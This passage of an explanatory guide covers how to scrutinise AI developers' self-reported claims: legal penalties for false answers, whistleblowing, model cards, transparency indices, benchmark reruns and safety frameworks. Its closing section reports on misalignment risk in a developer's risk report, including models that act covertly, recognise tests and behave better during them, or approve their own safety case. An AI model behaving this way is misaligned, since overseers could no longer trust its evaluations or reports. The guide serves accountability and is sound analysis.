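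The law also makes detection more likely by paying insiders, such as an engineer who knows without an inspection that the access logs don't exist. A private person can sue on the government's behalf, in a qui tam suit, and receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, according to Right Now Oregon's *False Claims Act Recoveries Hit Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). On a settlement the size of MORSECORP's, that comes to between $690,000 and $1.4 million.

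Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in the year to September 2025, while the government opened 401 investigations, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Right Now Oregon attributes more than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion to whistleblower cases. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that the total includes judgments still under appeal, one of them for $1.6 billion, so the government has not collected all of it. The chance of detection can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include the number of false claims that went unreported.

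### Rewarding companies that confess

Kaplow and Shavell argue that enforcers should offer a lower penalty to violators who report themselves. If the fine for a violation is $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%, a violator expects to lose $100,000 on average. If the enforcer lets anyone who confesses pay $100,000, or slightly less, violators have no reason to keep quiet. They also have no more reason to break the rules, because a violation still costs them about the same on average.

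When violators confess, the enforcer no longer has to look for them. If 300 of 1,000 companies are in violation and each inspection costs $50,000, inspecting a random tenth of all 1,000 costs $5 million. Once the 300 have confessed, inspecting a tenth of the other 700 costs $3.5 million. The enforcer still has to inspect the rest, because nobody would confess and pay a penalty if there were no chance of being caught.

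By this reasoning, the discount in the False Claims Act is too small. A court may reduce the damages from three times the government's loss to no less than twice the loss if the company cooperates fully and reports the violation within 30 days of learning about it, before any case has begun and before it knows of an investigation. Confessing therefore saves the company money only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds, the point at which the expected damages for staying silent equal twice the loss. Few companies are likely to think their chance of being caught is that high. In practice the Justice Department can settle for less, and Right Now Oregon reports that a senior department official stressed rewards for companies that disclose their own misconduct.

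The US Environmental Protection Agency offers a much larger discount. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic self-auditing, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60 can avoid the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation. It still has to pay back what it saved by breaking the rules. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

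*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compared 688 of these facilities with more than 19,000 others. It matched each one with facilities in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. After confessing, the facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than the matched group, and regulators inspected them 17% less often.

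The improvement came mainly from facilities with clean records, whose accidental releases fell by 23%. Releases fell by 7% at facilities with recent violations, which could easily be chance, and regulators did not inspect those facilities any less. A confession was therefore a good sign from a company that already had a good record, but weak evidence about the others. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) also found that companies that confessed later complied better with the law.

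The release counts come from the Toxics Release Inventory, so they are also self-reported. But companies that had just begun auditing themselves would probably notice more spills, which would raise their counts. The matching also can't rule out that the companies that confessed were already about to improve for another reason.

Sarah Stafford's *Should you turn yourself in* also found that regulators less often inspected hazardous waste facilities that confessed to violations, but in her study the larger benefit went to facilities with poor records. She found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to confess, as the theory predicts. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, a 2006 study, found no evidence that inspections made facilities more likely to confess.

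A bigger concern is which violations companies confess to. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations reported under the Audit Policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Failures of reporting and record-keeping made up 91.5% of the confessed violations but only 17% of the others. In one set of 600 confessed violations, 511 appear to have been a telephone company's failure to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Part of the difference arises because the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. But companies may also confess to trivial violations to earn goodwill and keep quiet about the rest. A buyer who reads an AI developer's list of admitted weaknesses should check whether admitting any of them would hurt the developer.

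### When penalties silence honest reporters

Pfaff and colleagues also describe how looking for its own faults can expose a company to fines. In the 1990s the brewer Coors paid for an expensive study of its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors told the state, which would not otherwise have known. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines.

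A developer could reasonably conclude that it should not check whether its own statements are true. Suppose it has told a customer that departed contractors can't access its model weights, but it suspects that some still can. If it never checks, there is perhaps a 5% chance that someone else finds out, and with a $2 million penalty the expected cost is $100,000. If it checks and finds the accounts, it creates emails and a report that an employee could leak or a court could demand. The chance rises to 30%, and the expected cost to $600,000. Closing the accounts would take an afternoon but wouldn't undo the false statement, so a developer that thinks only about its liability will leave them open.

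Regulators can reduce this problem by lowering the penalty for violations a company finds and reports itself, as the Audit Policy does, or by punishing companies for not looking, as the False Claims Act does when it treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Neither approach fully works alone, because a lower penalty gives a company no reason to report if it is confident nobody will find out, and a company can avoid the charge of deliberate ignorance with a superficial check.

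By 2001, 26 US states had laws that kept companies' environmental self-audits confidential, gave immunity to companies that reported violations, or did both. The Environmental Protection Agency called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them. Confidentiality would hurt anyone relying on an AI developer's self-assessment, because the internal audit is often the best evidence of whether the answers are true. A limited reduction in penalties for prompt disclosure keeps that evidence available. Companies' promises also seem to mean little without some supervision. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports from Jodi Short's research that watching companies works better than warning them.

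### What a false answer about AI can cost

No single law covers false answers about AI controls. What a developer risks depends mostly on who receives the answer.

| Who receives the false answer | What it can cost the developer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A US federal agency buying the system | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim | Federal money has to be involved |
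| The public, under California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Covers frontier developers' statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| The European Commission, about a general-purpose model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Covers answers to formal requests for information |
| US investors | Fines and lawsuits under securities law | The falsehood has to matter to investors |
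| A private customer, such as a hospital | Usually the loss that the customer can prove | The customer has to find out and sue |
| The OECD, in a Hiroshima report | Removal from the scheme | OECD staff do not check the answers |

The False Claims Act can also apply to developers that never deal with the government. Weil notes that a company may be liable for causing someone else to make a false claim. If a defence contractor relies on a developer's false security answers when it bills the government, the developer could be liable.

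Fixed maximum penalties do little to deter large companies. A $1 million penalty will not deter a developer that expects to make $5 million from a false statement, even if detection is certain, unless it would also lose customers. A maximum set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $300 million, and a one-in-ten chance of paying it would outweigh any gain below $30 million.

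Cases about false AI claims have so far involved much smaller sums. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. Those statements were marketing, and neither firm develops frontier models.

A private customer, such as a hospital, has the weakest protection. If a court awards the hospital only what it lost, and that equals what the developer gained, the developer breaks even when caught and profits when it isn't. The hospital can improve its position by making the developer's answers part of the contract, with a right to see evidence and to leave without paying if an answer proves false. But courts in many countries refuse to enforce contract penalties far above the harm done, so the hospital can't demand ten times its loss and will usually have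 to rely on making detection more likely.

Omissions are harder to punish than false statements. The EU's AI Act penalises "incomplete" as well as false information, but only in reply to an authority's request. Investors and consumers can sometimes complain about a half-truth that misled them, but a developer that leaves a question blank on a voluntary form generally breaks no law. Careful lawyers will advise developers to say less if they can be penalised for specific false statements but not for silence. A scheme that penalises false answers should therefore also make the questions compulsory.

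### Protection for staff who report false answers

Employees are often the only people who can tell that an answer is false. The False Claims Act forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents who report a violation or try to stop one, and anyone fired in retaliation can claim reinstatement and double back pay. The Act protects staff at an AI developer only if the false answer involves federal money.

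SB 53 protects frontier developers' staff who report serious dangers or breaches of that law, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who sees a colleague invent an answer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. EU whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Unlike the False Claims Act, neither SB 53 nor the EU rules give whistleblowers a share of the penalty, so an employee who reports a false answer risks their career without any financial reward.

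Companies' own policies can fill some of the gaps. In a late 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked five developers what their whistleblowing policies cover. One option was misleading communications to outsiders about AI capabilities, or discrepancies between public claims and internal practices. That describes a false questionnaire answer almost exactly. The Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the questions.

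| Concerns that the policy explicitly covers | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking the company's own safety framework | Yes | Not ticked | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure to suppress safety concerns | Yes | Not ticked | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading outsiders, or public claims that do not match practice | Not ticked | Not ticked | Yes | Yes |

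An engineer at OpenAI or xAI who reports a false answer may still have protection if the answer breaks the law. But many false answers to private customers would be contract matters, which the policies less clearly cover.

These replies are also self-assessments, and some are not very informative. All four developers chose the best available answer on the independence of their investigations, saying that the whistleblowing team can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all ticked "full" protection for staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators or journalists, when internal channels fail. OpenAI added in a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law, but didn't mention journalists there, so an employee thinking of talking to one should read the policy before relying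 on the tick.

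## How to read a model card

A model card can mislead readers without containing a false statement, because the developer decides which tests to report and how much to explain about them. Readers can catch much of this by asking what is missing, then what is vague, and finally whether other people get the same results when they run the tests. This order puts the easiest checks first. Anyone can spot a missing section in a few minutes, but repeating a test requires an engineer, access to the model and sometimes expensive computing.

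### What is missing

The largest studies of model cards look at Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and enthusiasts share AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. Of these, 74.3% described how the developer had trained the model, but only 17.4% had a section on its limitations and 15.4% had one on its evaluation. The cards of the 100 most downloaded models were better, but only 39% of them covered limitations.

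Some of the filled-in sections contained little information. Among the top 100 cards, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production". A disclaimer shifts responsibility to the user without identifying a specific weakness. Across all the cards, only about 30% of the limitations sections discussed problems with the data, and 27% discussed problems with the model.

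Writing a card doesn't take long. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none, and each took about 40 minutes. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately, so a developer that documents its work may gain users. Running the tests that belong in a card takes far longer, and an empty limitations section may mean that nobody looked for limitations.

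In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 more recent cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% bias, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A reader who searches for "limitations" and finds nothing should try "risks", "bias" and "caveats" before concluding that the developer omitted the subject.

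*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) is the largest and most recent measurement. It used software to convert the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into a standard list of fields. Virtually every model had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) were more than placeholder text.

| Study | What it covered | Limitations | Safety |
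|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | 17.4% | Not measured |
| Liang and colleagues | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 2022 | 39% | Not measured |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Often mentioned, rarely in depth | About 65% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, 2026 | 16.7% | 9.8% |

The two safety figures are so far apart mainly because the researchers counted differently. Mamirov and colleagues gave credit for any mention in a card, whereas Erfan and colleagues relied on software to recognise the information. That software found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. Since Liang and colleagues had found many such statements four years earlier, the software probably missed them, and it may have missed some safety information too. The true share is probably between 10% and 65%. The two figures of about 17% for limitations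 don't prove that nothing has changed since 2022, because the studies covered different models and used different methods.

When most developers leave a subject out, one more omission is weak evidence of a problem, even though the unravelling argument recommends treating every omission as bad news. If, for example, 95% of developers with a safety problem say nothing about safety, and so do 85% of developers without one, an omission multiplies the odds of a problem by only 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.1. An omission is much stronger evidence if the developer covered the same subject for its previous model, or if its closest competitors all cover it. The quickest useful check is therefore to compare the developer's last two or three cards.

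### What is vague

A developer can also mention a subject without giving any information about it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They scored, from 0 to 3, the detail on seven subjects in 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model and in 248 sources from after release, mostly academic papers and public leaderboards by outsiders. The subjects were bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

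The examples in this table are invented.

| Score | What the developer provides | What it might write about bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or a generic remark | "We believe in fair AI." |
| 1 | A vague mention of testing or of a problem | "We check our models for bias." |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "The model scores 82% on a standard bias benchmark." |
| 3 | Enough about the method to understand or repeat the test | The same score, with the questions, settings, grading rules and known weaknesses of the test |

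Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Half of the developers' reports at release had nothing on sensitive content, the subject they covered most often. Two-thirds had nothing on bias, 83% had nothing on privacy, and 92% had nothing on the people who label data. Reuel and colleagues found no report in which a developer said it had skipped an evaluation.

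However, the comparison is unfair to developers. A developer scored 0 on every subject it left out, while an outside paper counted only for the subjects it evaluated. The papers also had to be peer-reviewed, which favours those with a well-described method. Omitted subjects accounted for 873 of the 1,302 scores for reports at release. Excluding them would raise the developers' average to roughly 1.7, judging by the averages the study gives for each type of organisation. That is still well short of 2.64, but much of the original gap came from omitted subjects rather than vague reporting.

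The scale also measures detail, not truth, so a high score gives the reader something to check but doesn't show that the claim is accurate. A developer that invented both a result and a careful description of the method would get a 3. The researchers didn't judge whether the tests were any good either, so a thorough account of a poor benchmark would also score well.

Interviews for the same study provide unusually direct evidence that some of the silence is strategic. The researchers spoke to ten people who develop or evaluate models, five of them at for-profit companies, and promised them anonymity. A model designer said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Someone at another company said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".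 The designer added that evaluations are often run only if they help to sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

The interviews covered only ten people, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so they can't show how common this is, and the remark about the environment referred to companies in general. Some gaps have innocent causes. Interviewees complained that good tests don't exist for most of these subjects, and that some cloud providers won't disclose a data centre's postcode, which a developer needs to estimate its emissions.

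But a lack of methods cannot explain why developers stopped reporting figures they used to publish. The average score for reporting environmental costs was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Some of that fall may be due to a different mix of developers, since the first figure covers only four models. But reporting also declined within individual companies. Meta described its bias testing in detail for its early Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

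Developers sometimes later publish results that were missing from a model card, after many customers have already chosen a model. OpenAI released fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after the model. These later reports tend to be more thorough than those at release, so a buyer who read the card on launch day should check for new results before signing a contract.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

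Buyers who don't have time to compare cards can use the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score the leading developers each year. The index lists 100 pieces of information, from the size of a company's training data to its policy on whistleblowers, and gives the company one point for each it discloses. Because only disclosure earns points, a company could score well by fully describing poor safety practices. The AI Safety Index instead grades how companies manage risk.

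*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The index also changed between those years, so the drop doesn't by itself show that developers became much more secretive. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were modified and nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model to have. The set of companies changed as well, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI included for the first time.

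Comparing only the nine companies that appeared in both years removes one of these problems. Seven of them scored lower in 2025, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Developers clearly became less open in some respects. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. But nobody can say how much of the 17-point fall came from developers disclosing less and how much from harder questions.

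In 2025, seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the index, and these averaged about 54 points. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public documents, and those averaged about 25. The main reason for the gap is that a company writing its own report can reveal things it has never published, such as how its teams are organised. Companies that agree to take part may also be more open to begin with. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as whether the company has released its model's weights, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

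Wan and colleagues check whether an answer contains the information they asked for, and two of them score each answer separately. In 2025, the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies then had a chance to respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. But the method they describe has no step to check whether a company's statements are true. IBM, for example, got a point for disclosing that its Granite 3 8B model cost an estimated $10 million to build. Outsiders would find that very hard to estimate, so readers have to rely on IBM's figure.

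xAI's results show how much a score depends on the questions. The company got 14 out of 100 in the index, the joint lowest score, and zero on all seven subjects that Reuel and colleagues examined. Yet Mamirov and colleagues put it among the best developers, with about 80%. They had three language models search for and grade each developer's public documentation, and gave 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks such as cyberattacks. In the index, 34 of the 100 points are for data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, and xAI disclosed very little about these. The index also scored an older model, Grok 3, whereas the documents that Mamirov and colleagues reviewed included those for Grok 4.1. For a buyer who wants to know about jailbreaks, the jailbreak scores are more useful than the total.

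### What survives a rerun

A detailed result is most useful if someone else can repeat the test, and few developers make this easy. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published test results for their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts outsiders would need to reproduce them. Only IBM did so for its risk tests. Outsiders can still run public benchmarks on other developers' models, but they have to guess some of the settings.

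In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had paid for the creation of the benchmark, so Epoch AI was not fully independent, but the funding gave it no obvious reason to make o3 look worse.

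Chance cannot explain the gap. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Epoch AI used 290 problems, so its 10% score has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. OpenAI's 25% score probably came from an earlier set of 180 problems, which would make its margin about 6 points. The two ranges don't come close to overlapping.

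The gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's lower result had several possible innocent explanations, though. OpenAI may have let the model use much more computing power on each problem or given it better tools, and the earlier set of problems may have been easier. OpenAI had also adjusted the model for everyday use between testing it in December and releasing it to customers. OpenAI's original chart also included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's result. The 25% claim could therefore have been accurate and still misled customers about what they would get.

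Meta's Llama 4 Maverick raised a similar problem the same month. Meta advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. Its announcement mentioned that it had entered an "experimental chat version", which the public could not download. When LMArena tested the version Meta had released, it came 32nd. Developers try out many variants of a model, so having an experimental one is not suspicious, but buyers could not use its score to judge the model they would get.

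In both cases, the reader needed to know exactly which model the developer had tested and under what conditions. A card should give the full version name, the date, the number of attempts per question, and any tools or extra computing power used. If those details are missing, a buyer should expect the product to do somewhat worse than the card suggests, because a developer that can choose between several true figures will usually publish the best one. Finding the right version can be difficult, since six of the 13 companies in the index, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not disclose how they number and retire model versions.

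A rerun that gives the same result is reassuring, but it can't reveal every problem. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and it will do just as well when an outsider asks the same questions. Only the developer can fully check for this overlap, and none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed it. Outsiders can avoid the problem by writing new questions of the same kind. For instance, a hospital could test a model on 100 of its own anonymised cases, which would also be closer to the work it wants the model to do.

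### Reading a short risk statement

One statement in IBM's 2025 report for the Transparency Index is good for practice because it is short and better than most. In it, IBM gives seven scores for the model Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct on ATTAQ, a test of harmful behaviour, and notes that a high score is good.

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Deception | 0.87 |
| Harmful information | 0.86 |
| Violence | 0.86 |
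| Explicit content | 0.85 |
| Discrimination | 0.85 |
| Substance abuse | 0.84 |
| Leaks of personal information | 0.81 |

The most important gap, which is easy to overlook, is that these results are for Granite 3.0, while the index was scoring Granite 3.3. IBM may not have repeated the test, or someone may have copied an old answer or typed the wrong version number. Either way, a buyer of Granite 3.3 can't assume that the scores apply to it. The statement also doesn't cover cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, which would matter to a government, though perhaps not much to a hospital.

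On the scale of 0 to 3, the statement would probably get a 2, because it names a test and gives results but doesn't explain the method. Most importantly, it doesn't make clear what 0.85 means. It could mean that 85% of the model's answers were harmless, or it could be an average rating, which might hide a few terrible answers among many good ones. The statement also omits the number of questions, so readers will find it hard to tell whether the differences between the rows are more than chance. If the scores are shares of harmless answers and each row covers 200 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points, and even the gap between the best and worst rows could be chance.

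IBM does much better on the last question. Anyone can download the model, and IBM has published what outsiders need to repeat its risk tests. An engineer could first run ATTAQ on Granite 3.0 to check IBM's figures, and then run it on Granite 3.3 with the same settings. If the results for Granite 3.0 were lower than IBM's, the engineer should compare settings with IBM before suspecting that IBM's figures are wrong.

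A buyer without an engineer can still ask IBM whether it has tested Granite 3.3, how many questions each score covers, and what share of the answers were harmful. A hospital should ask to see some of the answers that failed on personal information, since that row has the lowest score and the model would handle patients' records.

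## How to read a frontier developer's safety framework and risk report

Model cards mostly report test results. A safety framework describes what a developer will do if the results are alarming, and in a risk report the developer argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. For both, the developer writes the standard, applies it and announces the result. Outsiders can ask whether a commitment is specific, whether the developer kept it, whether the developer changed it, and whether the evidence supports the stated level of risk. Answering the first three questions takes more patience than expertise. The fourth is harder, and the best answers so far have come from reviewers who saw material that isn't public.

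### Is the commitment specific?

A commitment is specific if the company's lawyer and its harshest critic would agree on what counts as breaking it. In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments. Under one of these, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company with such a team could say it had done.

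In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to devise their own test to score companies on this commitment. They asked whether a company named its trust and safety team and gave it enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, had published evidence of this. Most of the others might have passed a slightly softer test.

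A commitment in a safety framework needs at least the four details in this table. The wording is invented.

| Detail | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | "If a model shows dangerous capabilities" | "If a model completes 20 of our 40 cyberattack tests" |
| What the developer will do | "We will take appropriate measures" | "We will not use the model, even internally, until an outside team has failed to steal its weights" |
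| Who decides | "After internal review" | "The head of security decides, and the chief executive cannot overrule the decision" |
| What exceptions exist | "We may update this policy" | "We will publish any exception, with our reasons, within seven days" |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that leading developers often leave out the first and third details. Its reviewers found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds or clear authority to make decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

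Recent calls for a pause are vaguer still. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute points out that the companies did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Without those definitions, nobody could tell whether a company had broken its promise.

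### Was it kept?

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each of the 16 companies that had signed. They accepted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

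The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which signed as much as a year after the others, came last with 13%.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research the risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
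| Test models by attacking them | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The 92% figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

The study gives two average scores for protecting model weights. They differ by 6.25 points, entirely because Palantir scores zero in the text and 100% in the detailed results (100 points divided by 16 companies is 6.25). Readers can find this error only because the researchers published every individual score.

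Even the lower figure does not mean that companies broke their promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights carefully but say little about how, because the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but note that at least one company met each of the indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

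A company's silence is stronger evidence of inaction on some commitments than on others. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws in its models has to tell them about the scheme, or nobody will take part. The eight companies that scored zero on this commitment therefore probably had no such scheme for their AI models. A zero on the commitment to secure model weights is much weaker evidence about a company's actual security.

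A point also doesn't prove that a company kept its promise. OpenAI and Microsoft earned points for protecting model weights by stating that they had secure research environments and controlled access to them, but nobody inspected the environments or the controls. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it has partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

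Some companies have published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments, and these need to be read with the same care. Salesforce cited its reward scheme for reporting flaws but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public documents as sharing safety information, although the commitment was to share it with other companies and governments. A web page from Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside what the company says it has done to meet them. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic did those things, but it saves an outsider hours of searching and makes gaps easier to spot.

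### Was it changed?

A developer can comply with its current framework by first removing the commitments it would have broken. The Future of Life Institute tracks such changes in its twice-yearly index. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and graded the developers from A to F in each area. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

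Some of the evidence comes from a 34-question survey of the developers, covering whistleblowing, outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and general safety practices. The answers fill gaps in the public record, but they are self-assessments, so the grades depend partly on what developers chose to report. Taking part in the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

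| Developer | Overall grade | Safety framework | Plans for existential risks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

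The five developers that answered the survey took the top five places. Developers with better practices may be more willing to describe them, or the experts may have found more to reward in their answers. The grades also reflect the institute's views. For example, one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a developer can lose marks for disagreeing with its campaign. The grades for individual areas are more useful than the overall grade.

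The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic still has the best grade for its framework because the experts also judged how well it identifies and manages risks.

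The companies' main reason is competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* in February that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them.

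*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post by a frequent critic of the AI companies, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, who had listed the end of the unilateral pause commitment among the company's failings. Amodei argued that Anthropic's sacrifices for safety, such as supporting SB 53 and blocking biological misuse, far outweighed that list.

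The competition argument may well be right that if only the most careful developer pauses, the most powerful models will come from less careful companies. But the developers knew they had competitors when they made the promises, and the promises were valuable because keeping them would require sacrifices. Conditions that depend on competitors also weaken each other. If each of four developers will relax its safeguards once another has done so, one developer's defection can lead the other three to relax theirs.

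Readers of a framework should therefore give less weight to a commitment that would be burdensome to keep and easy to remove. They should also compare the current version with the previous one, particularly the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two thresholds since its last report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Listing the changes is good practice, but when a developer moves a threshold and then reports that its models are below it, readers should ask whether the models were also below the old one.

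### Does the evidence support the stated risk?

The August report covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July 2026. Its longest argument is about misalignment, when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

The argument has eight claims. The most important are that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes and behaving better during them. This list is much more useful than the generic disclaimers in many model cards because it gives the reader something specific to investigate.

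Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the risk assessment. Any errors it found would be worth reading about, but its approval is much less informative, because a misaligned model would have good reason to approve an argument that it was safe.

In October, METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers leaned towards the same conclusion as Anthropic, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

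It matters which reason is right, because capabilities are improving quickly. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have dangerous aims, to be capable of acting on them, and to get past the safeguards. If each chance assumes that the previous condition holds, then:

risk = P(dangerous aims) × P(capable enough) × P(safeguards fail)

With the invented figures below, the developer and the reviewer agree completely about the risk today.

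| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has dangerous aims | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that it is capable enough | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 25% | 50% |
| Risk today | 0.1% | 0.1% |
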